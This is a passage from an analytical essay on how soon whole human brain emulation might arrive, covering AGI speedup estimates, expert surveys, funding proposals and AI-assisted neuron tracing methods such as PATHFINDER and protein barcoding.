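| 42 years (20 years later) | 12.9 | 6.6 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 72 years (50 years later) | 22.1 | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

The 70% is a guess, but there is some evidence to compare it with. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI and modelled how much AI could speed up science. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, says that researchers in biology, chemistry and materials science spend about 40% of their time on physical work. The model predicts that if AI did everything else, the same budget would produce three to four times as much scientific output, compared with 15 to 16 times as much in computing, mathematics and statistics.

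The formula also gives a speedup of a little over three times, from 22 years to 6.8, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Anthropic's model measures output, and a field can produce more results each year without finishing any one project sooner. If 40% of the work on emulation were physical, the formula would give a lag of about 8.9 years at p = 1.

### Whether Amodei's forecast fits together

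If AI makes neuroscience ten times faster, as Amodei expects, Schons's 22 years would become just over two. That is well within the 5 to 10 years in which Amodei thinks uploading is unlikely. He writes only two sentences about uploading and mentions "significant technological and societal challenges" without saying what they are.

He may think emulation is much further off than Schons does. If research went ten times faster than normal, emulation would take more than a decade only if it were more than a century away without AI. Schons's date may also be a poor estimate of when emulation would arrive without AI, because he expected AI to help with some steps.

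Amodei may also have a harder goal in mind than Schons does. He describes uploading as capturing the pattern and dynamics of a human brain and running them as software, which sounds like a personal emulation. Schons's date is for a generic one, which should come sooner.

The tenfold figure might also not apply to emulation. Amodei derives it from the rate of discovery across all of biology, where many teams can work on unrelated problems at once. Emulation needs specific advances, some of which depend on others. If AI only doubled the speed of that work, 22 years would become 11.

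Finally, society might delay emulation, for example if governments forbid the emulation of people or require years of animal tests first. Such a delay would add to the lag whatever the values of s and p, because it doesn't depend on the speed of research. Its length can vary widely. In Amodei's own example, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, far faster than usual, and he thinks two months would have been enough.

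Each of these explanations would make his position consistent, but their implications differ. Someone waiting for a generic emulation for research could accept Amodei's general argument and still expect one within a few years of AGI.

### What neuroscientists expect

The best evidence that emulation is much further away than Schons thinks is a survey in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), which 312 neuroscientists answered between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 had contributed to recent meetings of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

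The researchers defined emulation in much the usual way, but required the emulation's behaviour to be indistinguishable from the original brain's. They asked by what year someone would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. Each person gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident it would have happened, and the table shows the median answers.

| Animal | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
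|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

With the human date of 2125, T₀ in the formula is about 99 years. The lag is then about 30 years if physical work doesn't speed up and 6.6 years if physical work goes five times faster. If everything goes ten times faster, the lag is about ten years, which is at the edge of Amodei's window. His forecast therefore makes much more sense if he shares the average neuroscientist's view of how hard emulation is.

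The 2125 figure is imprecise because respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. The question as published also doesn't mention AI. Some respondents may not have thought about AI at all, and others may have assumed that it would help, in which case dividing their answer by ten counts that help twice.

Only 12.1% of the memory researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded, even though completing the survey paid $75 and $20 respectively. The invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for emulation and its opponents are less likely to have been especially eager to respond. But expertise in memory doesn't make someone good at forecasting how quickly engineers can build microscopes. Schons spent a year studying the whole process, and his estimate deserves at least as much weight, though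 he could easily be too hopeful about a field he wants to promote.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked about an obstacle that faster research might not remove. They described an animal's brain that had been fixed with chemicals and then cooled for storage, under ideal conditions. The median estimate was a 41% chance that the preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but most answers clustered around 10% and 75%.

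The median chance that an emulation made from such a brain could reproduce the animal's long-term memories was 40% if researchers had recordings of brain activity only from other members of the species. It rose to 62% if they had also recorded the same animal's brain cells in detail. Researchers couldn't make those recordings for a person who had already died. If the preserved structure doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the memories, even a superintelligence couldn't recover them from a perfect scan. This would be less of a problem for a generic emulation, which doesn't need any particular person's memories.

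### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

The difference between thinking and testing is already visible in science. AI has solved some open problems in mathematics, and AI companies now publish its proofs to show what their models can do (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Scientific American, 2026). Producing such a proof doesn't require building an instrument or waiting for a cell to grow.

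Experimental scientists have had a different experience. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

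Codreanu told Hall that a computer can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about what a protein does, someone has to make the protein and test it in a living system. About 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its work.

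The survey has weaknesses. Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and people's estimates of their own time savings are often unreliable. Most of the research team works for Google, which sells AI, although other findings would have flattered the company more than a shortage of laboratory capacity. A backlog can also grow because scientists have more ideas to choose from, even if experiments haven't become slower. If AI helps scientists pick better ideas, they may need fewer experiments to reach the same result.

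*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of the academic scientists who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would complete research tasks faster. The respondents were enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's research messages. Most of what they do with AI raises s in the formula. There is little evidence so far that AI has raised p by much in biology.

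### Whether robots and parallel laboratories could help

Current AI is a poor guide to p after AGI, because AGI could change how laboratories work. Amodei imagines AI as a biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement. He expects AI to find ways, over time, around the obstacles that hold it back at first. For example, it might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now must learn from live animals.

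A change of this kind has already happened in brain mapping. In 2023, according to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years. He now thinks it could take about five, partly because of advances in expansion microscopy. Neither estimate has been tested, but the expected time fell by about two-thirds without AGI, and some of the expected savings are in physical work.

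James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that automated laboratories can handle only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate. These laboratories can also be very expensive. Emulation research involves animals at several stages, so it would probably be among the later kinds of biology to benefit from automation.

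If robots became capable enough, running many laboratories at once would speed up some physical work much more than the rest. Suppose that half of the 6.6 years of physical work in the example consists of tasks that many machines can share, such as imaging tissue, and the other half consists of experiments that must be done one after another. With ten times as many machines, the first half would take about four months, but the second would still take 3.3 years, so the physical work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times faster. Even with unlimited machines, p could not reach 5 if more than a fifth of the physical work had to happen in sequence at its present pace.

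AGI could shorten that sequence by reducing the number of experiments needed. Amodei suggests AI could design each round better and learn more from it, so the next round could focus on the important questions. If better design cut the number of rounds from ten to three, and ten times as many machines shared the rest of the work, p would reach 5 and the lag would be about a year and a half. If experiments on the tissue kept giving unexpected results and researchers still needed all ten rounds, the lag would be nearly four years.

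## The view that specialised AI and money could bring it before AGI

Some people argue that, with a large enough budget, researchers could produce a human brain emulation before AGI, using AI not much more general than today's. Specialised AI can already trace neurons through images and help fit models to recordings, but the people trying to build emulations have very little money.

Falling cost estimates for mapping a mouse brain give this view some support. Schons reports that in 2023 the Wellcome Trust expected imaging to cost $200 million to $300 million and human proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* reports that E11 Bio, a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping methods, expects to deliver the whole map in five years for $100 million once its tools are ready. Nearly all the saving would be in proofreading, which better software and labels can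 reduce without AGI. But E11 Bio has not yet mapped a mouse brain, and a map is only one part of an emulation.

The field is short of money. The 2026 memo that gave the one-year schedule puts spending on emulation at perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, so $1 billion would equal decades of funding at the current rate.

### Dalrymple's plan for uploads before 2040

Dalrymple's 2023 plan describes what researchers might do with a very large budget. They would film activity in small pieces of living human neural tissue, then scan the structure of the same pieces in detail. They would use machine learning to work out how the structure relates to the activity. Then they would scan a whole human brain, which nobody can film in such detail, and use that relationship to turn the scan into equations.

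Dalrymple's main worry was that the scan might have to tell apart dozens of membrane proteins, because a light microscope can distinguish only a few colours at a time. He suggested repeatedly washing one set of coloured tags out of the tissue and adding another, though this might damage the tissue. Alternatively, chemists could join several dyes into one tag with a recognisable mixture of colours, but Dalrymple, who called chemistry his weakness, wasn't sure this would work.

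He estimated the cost of the microscopes in the discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. Expanding the brain and spinal cord elevenfold in each direction gives about 1.9 cubic metres of tissue. A fast light microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second, so imaging all of it would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds of microscope time. Finishing in ten years would require about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. That excludes research and staff. The discussion's organiser said the whole plan would take 15 years and about $500 billion.

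Dalrymple also costed a much cheaper version that uses X-rays from synchrotrons, a type of particle accelerator. Three hundred X-ray stations at $10 million each could scan the expanded brain in ten years for $3 billion, if further research made them ten times faster. But X-rays can distinguish very few labels, so this version works only if researchers can infer the membrane proteins from the shapes of neurons and synapses. To test whether they can, they would still need the difficult chemistry to label the proteins in samples from every area of the brain, though on far less tissue.

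When the organiser asked what he would do with $1 billion, Dalrymple said he would set up several small organisations, each working on one technical problem. Between them, they would develop the protein labels, build an X-ray station for brain imaging, design robotic assembly lines for microscopes, grow organoids containing many types of human neuron, train software to turn scans into equations, and finish emulating the worm. Little of this needs AGI, and the results would show whether the full plan was worth its much larger budget.

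Dalrymple had already given up on uploading by the time readers were discussing the plan. The organiser thought uploading was promising because it would let people who work on AI safety think faster. Dalrymple told a commenter that he had stopped pursuing it partly because he didn't think this would "save the world", even if the uploads could learn. A 15-year project started in 2027 would finish in about 2042, so it would have to go faster than planned to meet the 2040 target.

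### Organoids as a test loop

Dalrymple wanted to test his plan on organoids, which are clumps of laboratory-grown neurons. Researchers can film all of an organoid's activity before scanning it. Each round would test the labels, microscopes, image analysis and neuron models together.

Thiergart suggested engineering organoids so that the important parts of their synapses glow without added dyes. Dalrymple was wary of this because the organoids were meant as practice for scanning an ordinary human brain, and ones that were easier to scan would be a less useful test.

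If the project failed, Sandberg thought the most likely reason would be that nobody had managed to go from living tissue to a scan, from the scan to a simulation, and then back to the tissue with a better experiment. This cycle would sometimes require inventing a new kind of measurement. He said many clever people can solve well-defined problems, but people have a poor record of setting up projects that keep producing such problems. Dalrymple also worried that a project might neglect this cycle by default, but he thought the technology to carry it out already existed.

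Thiergart also doubted that lessons from small pieces of tissue would carry over to a brain. One region may need signals from others to work normally, so a model could predict an isolated clump of neurons well and still leave out something essential. Sandberg gave the example of brain rhythms, which almost any network with feedback produces. Finding a rhythm in an organoid therefore doesn't show that it does anything useful. He thought researchers would need to look at behaviour to tell whether a rhythm was useful, and organoids don't have any behaviour to look at.

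In 2023, Dalrymple knew of nobody trying to emulate an organoid. Laboratories were using organoids as substitutes for brains. Emulating one still seems worth trying, because it needs only a handful of microscopes and a failure would reveal problems before anyone paid for a whole-brain scan. A success would prove much less. One commenter wanted to see a working worm emulation before anyone attempted larger brains.

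### The groups working on emulation now

Eon Systems, a small company in San Francisco, comes closest to acting on the view that emulation can be done soon. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), its chief executive, Michael Andregg, says the technology would help to treat brain diseases, reveal the algorithms behind natural intelligence and let people upload themselves. The fly is a simplified brain model controlling a virtual body. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company describes it as a first step that combines components other researchers had published. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* disputes that it is an upload.

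Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and a human brain in the long term, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* calls the mouse target ambitious because researchers took nine years to map part of the mouse's visual system. Eon's known funding is also small for such a goal. Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, announced a $3.5 million seed round.

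*Upload the Human*, apparently a draft of Eon's homepage, gives far bolder targets. It is not on the company's website, so Eon may not stand by the figures. The draft offers the first human uploads in "year 2" at $7 million each, with the price falling to $100,000 by year 6. Each upload would take four months. The draft also gives a scanning rate of one cubic millimetre a month. At that rate, scanning a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take roughly 42 years. Scanning a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres in four months would require a rate 300,000 times higher.

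A faster scanner would not be enough either, because Eon would still have to turn the scan into a working model. According to the draft, what remains is "a data problem, not a science problem". If so, money might solve it. But if the scans leave out something that affects how neurons behave, more scans of the same kind won't help.

The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit funded by donations, has nearly 100 team members and works on every stage of emulation. Its newsletter, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), describes its largest research project, the Brain Emulation Challenge. The challenge will give researchers simulated scans and recordings of artificial brains whose workings are known, and score their reconstructions. It closely resembles the test Sandberg suggested in 2023. As of December 2025, the foundation was still preparing to launch the challenge.

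The foundation also helps to run a competition for reading memories from brain tissue. In 2025 the competition awarded $25,000 to each of four papers. It also offers $100,000, a tiny sum compared with the cost of a scan, for the first decoding of a non-trivial memory from a map of synapses alone. The organisers hope this will happen within a few years. Success would be good evidence that scans contain the information needed to emulate a particular person.

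Other money goes to technology that emulation could use. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project by Davi Bock, whose laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome. The laboratory now wants to make the method available across biology. E11 Bio's protein barcodes help software tell one neuron from another. Dalrymple pointed out that labelling cells this way is a different problem from identifying the proteins in their membranes, so even complete success would not remove what he sees as the main obstacle to emulation.

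None of these groups has anywhere near the funding that Dalrymple's plan requires, so their progress so far is weak evidence of what $100 billion could do. It does suggest that emulation is unlikely to arrive before AGI unless funding soon increases enormously.

### What early spending would save

The memo's author accepts that emulation might come much sooner if it received the hundreds of billions of dollars now going into AI, but doesn't expect this before AGI. For more realistic sums, the author estimates how much work done before AGI would shorten the wait for emulation afterwards.

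| AGI arrives in | Field's total spending before then | Months saved by the whole field | Months saved by $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 | 0.3 |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 | 0.1 |

The time savings are small mainly because the author expects AGI to redo most of the intellectual work. Scanning mice and building microscopes could happen while AGI looked for the update rules, so doing them early wouldn't make the project finish sooner.

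The last column credits the $100 million in proportion to its share of the field's total spending. In the five-year case, it would make up about 30% of the enlarged total, so it gets credit for 30% of one month. This is an average, and extra money could easily do better or worse. The figures for the whole field are the author's judgement.

The 0.3 months can be checked against the memo's other numbers. The author estimates that a million measurements of laboratory-grown neurons would cost about $100 million and might be enough to find the update rules if they are simple. If that money bought measurements that AGI would otherwise have to order, it could save up to three months, the time the neurons take to mature. That is ten times the memo's estimate. The two figures agree only if the early measurements have about a one in ten chance of being the right ones. That's a defensible guess, given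 how little anyone knows about what to measure, but a well-chosen experiment could have better odds.

Early work keeps its value best when it produces something that takes a long time to make. Recordings of the same mice over months are a good example, because AGI couldn't make them any faster. Donated brains would remain useful if researchers stored spare tissue, since they could label it again when they learned which molecules mattered. A finished mouse scan might lack those labels, but AGI could start testing models on it immediately.

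Trained staff would also be valuable, because AI without a body would need people to handle tissue. Microscopes wear out or become obsolete in perhaps three to five years, so buying thousands of them makes sense only if AGI is close. A factory that makes them should stay useful longer, especially if it can adapt to new designs. Analysis software and theories of how neurons work would probably lose the most value, since AGI could improve on them within weeks.

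Some of the cheapest useful projects would identify missing data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that about $100,000 could pay for a catalogue of public datasets or a study of which data researchers most need for each species. AGI could do this work too, but people need the results before then to decide which slow experiments to start now.

The memo also finds that little time is saved partly because its lag is short, and the time saved can't exceed the lag. In the previous section's example, AGI left 6.6 years of physical work that went no faster than before. Finishing a year of that work before AGI would bring emulation a year closer. So people who expect a long lag have much more reason to spend money now than people who expect a short one.

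### If AGI is slow or governments halt it

If AGI took several decades, or if governments stopped AI development before AGI, specialised AI and money would be the main route to emulation, and researchers would have time to follow something like Schons's path from flies to mice to people. The memo's main argument would then not apply, because there would be no AGI to redo the early work.

The memo considers a different kind of halt, in which AI can already do most of the research but governments ban further development while people build emulations. Emulations take T months, and early spending saves Δ of them. If the ban has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the chance that the early spending makes the difference between finishing in time and finishing too late is:

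e^(−h(T − Δ)) − e^(−hT)

With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, this is at most about 0.9%. It is lower if the ban is very stable, because emulations would arrive in time without the early work, or very fragile, because they would arrive too late even with it. If early work saved three months, the maximum would be about 10.5%. The author also gives only a 1% chance to a future in which emulations are useful for safety and the world agrees on such a ban, so even the larger figure would make little difference overall.

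### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

Research on emulation might also bring AGI closer by showing AI developers how the brain learns. The memo estimates that $100 million would speed up AI by only about a day. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days

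The author's range is 0.2 to 4 days. The 3% comes mostly from history. Of the major AI advances listed in the memo, only the idea of neural networks (1958) and convolutional networks for images (1989) drew heavily on neuroscience. The author also considers a 20% chance per decade of a discovery about the brain that speeds up AI by five years. Using 20% instead of 3% gives about two and a half days.

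An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that emulation research is harmful by default. Its author expects AGI to wipe out humanity, and thinks a complete human emulation might help prevent this. But researchers would first have to produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a neuron changes over days. AI companies could use these discoveries well before anyone had a complete emulation. Since most projects would stop partway, they would mainly make AI more powerful. The author doubts that a large project could keep its results secret long enough to avoid this.

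The essay also suggests that neuroscience has given AI little because it hasn't yet come close to explaining how brains learn, so the historical record might mislead. That's a reasonable objection to the memo's 3%, which is an average over research that never got near an emulation. But the danger would be serious only if emulation research made great progress before AGI arrives. With current budgets that seems unlikely, so the argument applies mainly to the kind of huge project that Dalrymple described.

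Investors seem more interested in using the brain to improve AI than in copying it. Flourish, which studies real neurons to build AI that uses much less power, has raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026). The amount raised is more than 140 times Eon's seed round. Groups that work on brains also advertise the benefits for AI. Andregg lists discovering intelligence algorithms among Eon's purposes, and E11 Bio (2024) says a mouse connectome could provide blueprints for "powerful brain-inspired AI systems".

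The essay's author is less worried about projects that map the brain without trying to understand how it learns. Dalrymple's plan might partly qualify as one because it left out the update rules. But the author thinks an emulation that can't learn would be about as useful as a modern language model, which people already have.

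## How far AI has taken over the tracing of neurons

AI has probably replaced more human work in tracing neurons than in any other step towards emulation. The first worm map took 16 years by hand. In a fly's brain, software now does most of the tracing and people correct its mistakes. But *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) describes that checking as the slowest part of making a map and calls the reconstruction of whole mammal brains "far out of reach".

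### How the software works and where it fails

Segmentation begins once software has aligned the microscope's images into a three-dimensional block of points. Some neural networks work outward from a single point. Others estimate whether two neighbouring points lie inside the same neuron, and a second program then groups the points with the strongest links.

The software usually produces many fragments first, then joins them step by step into whole neurons. Missing a join causes a split error, and making a wrong one causes a merge error. Both often happen where a slice is missing or damaged, or where the stain is uneven. *Global Neuron Shape Reasoning with Point Affinity Transformers* (Troidl, Knittel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the networks also tend to process only a small region at a time. A join can therefore look right close up but produce a cell with a shape that no neuron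 has.

A split usually removes some synapses from a neuron. A merge is worse because it gives two neurons each other's connections, so in a model a signal sent to one would also drive the other. Merges can also form chains, so that if neuron A is wrongly joined to B and B to C, all three become one object.

A standard result about random networks shows how quickly this gets out of hand. Suppose each neuron has on average c false links to other neurons, scattered at random. The share S of all neurons that end up in one giant object satisfies:

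S = 1 − e^(−cS)

When c is below 1, the only solution is S = 0, and the false links produce only small clumps. When c is 1.4, they join about half of the brain's neurons into a single object.

Surprisingly few mistakes are enough to reach that threshold. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*, note that people made over a million manual fixes to trace about 1,500 neurons in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, or roughly 700 per neuron. Suppose software had to make 700 joins per neuron and got one in a thousand wrong. Each neuron would then have 1.4 false links on average, because every false join affects two neurons. Real merges happen between neighbours and not at random, so the exact threshold would differ, but 99.9% accuracy on each join could still be far too low.

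### What a traced neuron costs

The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen a great deal since the 1980s, but mostly for small animals. Schons gives these figures:

| Case | Cost per neuron | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| First worm map, 1980s | About $16,500 | Whole reconstruction |
| Recent maps of small animals | About $100 | Whole reconstruction |
| Rodents | About $1,000 | Proofreading alone |
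| Mouse brain for $1 billion | $10 | Whole reconstruction |
| Human brain for $1 billion | $0.01 | Whole reconstruction |

Schons gives fruit flies as the example for the $100 figure, while Zanichelli and colleagues attribute it to larval zebrafish. The discrepancy makes little difference because the two brains have similar numbers of neurons.

Rodent neurons take longer to proofread than fly neurons because they are bigger and have many more branches. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The fly estimate is consistent with the first complete fly brain map, which took about 33 person-years of proofreading for 140,000 neurons, or about 28 minutes each.

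The estimates for mice are much less certain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At Schons's figure of $1,000 per neuron, it would cost $70 billion. On any of these figures, proofreading costs more than 20 times as much as imaging, which the Trust expected to take about five years with 20 electron microscopes. Human labour was therefore the main reason a mouse map was unaffordable.

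### Judging a neuron by its shape

Google's PATHFINDER, released in May 2025, is the biggest reported advance in reducing that labour. *Accelerating Neuron Reconstruction with PATHFINDER* (Januszewski, Templier and colleagues) describes a system that divides the images into fragments, looks for ways to assemble them, and evaluates whether the resulting shapes are plausible.

*MoGen* (Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the last step. A program called SHAPE takes 8,192 points on the surface of a piece of a proposed neuron, all within 10 micrometres of a central point, and estimates whether the piece could be real. Its real training examples came from axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, after people had checked them. The researchers made false examples by sticking together pieces of two different axons. PATHFINDER then uses SHAPE's scores to choose which joins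 to accept.

Januszewski and colleagues tested PATHFINDER on all the axons in a block of mouse cortex. They trained SHAPE on 1,795 of these axons and used another 263 for validation. PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method. They calculate that this would make proofreading a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates.

The tenfold fall in errors is a measurement, but the 84-fold gain depends partly on how accurate those earlier estimates were. Nobody has yet proofread a whole mouse brain by either method. The validation axons came from the same block of tissue as the training axons, so the system might do worse in other brain regions or with poorer images.

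SHAPE would improve with more proofread examples, but these are slow to make. Rieger and colleagues therefore trained a second model, MoGen, to generate artificial fragments. Human experts couldn't tell its fragments from real ones. The researchers generated 126 million false shapes and used them for 10% of SHAPE's false examples, which reduced PATHFINDER's remaining errors by 4.4%. They estimate that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If that is 4.4% of the work, PATHFINDER leaves people about 3,600 person-years of proofreading.

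Other laboratories have automated different parts of the job. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes software that converts a neuron into a branching diagram and applies rules about what a normal neuron looks like. In *Autoproof* (2025), Huang, Katz and colleagues at Janelia trained a model on past corrections made by people. The model achieved 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure at 80% less cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments without human help, a task that would have taken a proofreader four years.

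### Giving each neuron a barcode

E11 Bio labels neurons to make them easier for software to tell apart. Its method, PRISM, uses 18 proteins that fill a cell and that antibodies can distinguish. Researchers put the gene for each protein into a virus and inject the mixture of viruses into a living mouse's brain. Each neuron takes up a random selection of them and makes the corresponding proteins. In principle, 18 proteins allow 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 different combinations, or barcodes.

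The researchers then slice the brain, expand the tissue fivefold and stain it in seven rounds, washing out one set of antibodies before adding the next. Software first uses the barcodes to find the boundaries between neurons, which prevents many merges. It then joins nearby fragments with matching barcodes, even across a gap where a slice is missing. This second step is especially valuable because shape alone provides little evidence when part of the neuron is absent.

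In a piece of mouse hippocampus, the barcodes let the software trace a neuron about eight times further before making an error. That gain is relative to a single-colour version of the same images, so it can't be compared with PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain. The piece was only 0.01 cubic millimetres, a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain.

Only 80% of the cells had a barcode that no other cell shared, and two neurons with the same barcode can still be merged by mistake. This problem would grow in a whole mouse brain, where about 700 neurons would share each barcode if there were 100,000 distinct barcodes, as Payne and colleagues estimate. But the software only needs to distinguish neurons that pass close to one another. The company hopes to double the number of proteins, which would allow about 69 billion combinations. It thinks a version of the method that also shows the unlabelled neurons could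 make maps 100 times cheaper.

Using barcodes on people would be much harder, because neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive. A donor, or someone who wanted to be uploaded, would have to receive viruses throughout the brain before death. Barcodes can't help with an already preserved brain. So even if barcodes make mouse maps cheap, tracing a human brain may have to rely mostly on shape.

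### Language models as proofreaders

Proofreaders judge images on a screen, which a general-purpose AI model might also be able to do. In *ConnectomeBench*, Brown, Kirjner and colleagues (2025) tested several models that had no special training for the task. They showed the models places where people had corrected the fly map or the mouse sample, each drawn from three angles, and asked for a judgement. They gave the same questions to trained students and to a small image network they had trained for the task. The table gives the scores on both datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

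| Question | Best language model | Small trained network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should these two pieces be joined? | 75–79% | 67–72% | 84–90% |
| Does this piece contain a false merge? | 62–63% | 77–80% | 74–80% |

OpenAI's o4-mini was the best language model on both questions. The researchers read its explanations and found mistaken assumptions. For example, it treated a wide gap between two pieces as proof that they didn't belong together, although a missing slice can cause such a gap. The researchers added seven rules to the instructions, after which the model made fewer of these mistakes and its scores on joins improved.

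The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores describe the AI of that time better than current AI. The human scores may also be too low. Real proofreaders can rotate a neuron and look at the original images, while the students saw only three views and judged about 50 examples of each kind.

High scores on a test like this may not be enough, because half the examples in the merge test were errors, while most places in a real map are correct. Suppose a program checks a million places, 1% of which contain a false merge, and correctly classifies 80% of the places with a merge and 80% of those without. It finds 8,000 of the 10,000 merges but raises 198,000 false alarms. People would have to check every alarm, or the program would cut apart thousands of correctly traced neurons. A useful automatic proofreader needs to be right far more often, or at least to flag the judgments that are likely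 to be wrong.

### Enough for a mouse, but not for a human

Schons gives the speed of proofreading with PATHFINDER as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. A cubic millimetre contains a billion cubic micrometres, so the hours for a whole brain are:

Mouse (500 mm³): 5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours

Human (1.2 million mm³): 1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 18 billion hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 3,700 person-years. This is close to the 3,600 implied by the MoGen figures, though both probably come from the same Google estimates. It is more than 100 times the work that went into the first fly brain map, but 2,000 proofreaders could finish it in under two years.

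At an assumed $20 an hour, the human labour would cost about $150 million. Adding the Wellcome Trust's $200 million to $300 million for imaging brings the total to $350 million to $450 million, or about $5 to $6 per neuron. That is below the $10 per neuron Schons thinks a mouse project could afford. If PATHFINDER works as well across the brain as it did in the test, the cost of human labour no longer rules out a mouse map.

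PATHFINDER would leave about 12 minutes of proofreading per neuron. At that rate, proofreading a human brain would take about nine million person-years and cost around $360 billion at the same wage. Schons's target is about a cent per neuron, which would pay for less than two seconds of work. Even if imaging were free, proofreading would have to become another 400 times cheaper to meet that target.

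The calculation also assumes that a cubic millimetre of human brain takes as long as one of mouse brain. The best evidence on this comes from the sample of human cortex published in 2024, which contains more than 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses (Lauenburg, Troidl and colleagues, 2025, *SynAnno*). According to the 2026 memo with the one-year schedule, expert reviewers spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they worked on. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours without better software.

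This is probably an underestimate, because many of the neurons' branches extend beyond the sample, and a reviewer can correct only the parts inside it. In a whole brain, an axon may run for many centimetres.

### What would remove people from the process

Improvements as small as those seen so far won't be enough for a human brain. Making proofreading 400 times cheaper would take about 133 successive improvements as large as MoGen's 4.4%. Combining methods might bring a larger gain. For instance, one program could propose joins, another could judge the shape of the whole neuron, and a more capable AI could look at the few cases where they disagree.

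More training data would also help, and every finished map provides examples for the next one. A proofread mouse brain could therefore make later mouse brains much cheaper to map. Human neurons have no comparable source of examples. People have finished proofreading very few of the neurons in the human sample, and none of these includes all of the cell's distant branches.

Some tracing mistakes begin in the laboratory, when a slice is lost and even better software can only guess what was on it. Payne and colleagues say that nobody has yet traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue measuring a millimetre in all three dimensions, and a mouse brain is about 500 times that volume. Damaging fewer slices would make every tracing method work better, but that is physical work that AGI couldn't do by thinking faster.

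AGI could, however, do the rest, since by definition it could do what a human proofreader does at a screen. Two million copies working nonstop at human speed could get through 18 billion hours of proofreading in about a year. So could 200,000 copies at ten times human speed, and Amodei expects far more copies than that. The copies would be expensive if each used as much computing power as a large language model, so small specialised networks would probably still do most of the checking. But tracing should add little to the lag, and people who expect a long lag rarely give tracing as their reason.

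People could still check the accuracy of the finished map by examining a random sample of neurons. If experts examined 3,000 neurons and found no false merges, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one neuron in 1,000 had one. At 40 hours per neuron, this would take about 60 person-years. A larger brain wouldn't require a larger sample, although human neurons would take longer to check. The experts would also have to be good enough to notice the errors.

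### Whether leftover errors would matter

No large map is free of errors. Huang and colleagues consider a completely correct map intractable, so they aim to include as many of the connections as possible. Researchers have already built useful models on imperfect maps. The model of a fly's feeding circuit, for example, matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But its makers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering, which would also have hidden the effects of many wrong connections.

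A brain emulation could probably tolerate many small splits. A mouse neuron receives signals from thousands of others, and losing a random 1% of those inputs might change little. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue through injury or surgery can often still think and speak. Researchers could also adjust the remaining synapses in the model until the neuron behaved as it does in recordings.

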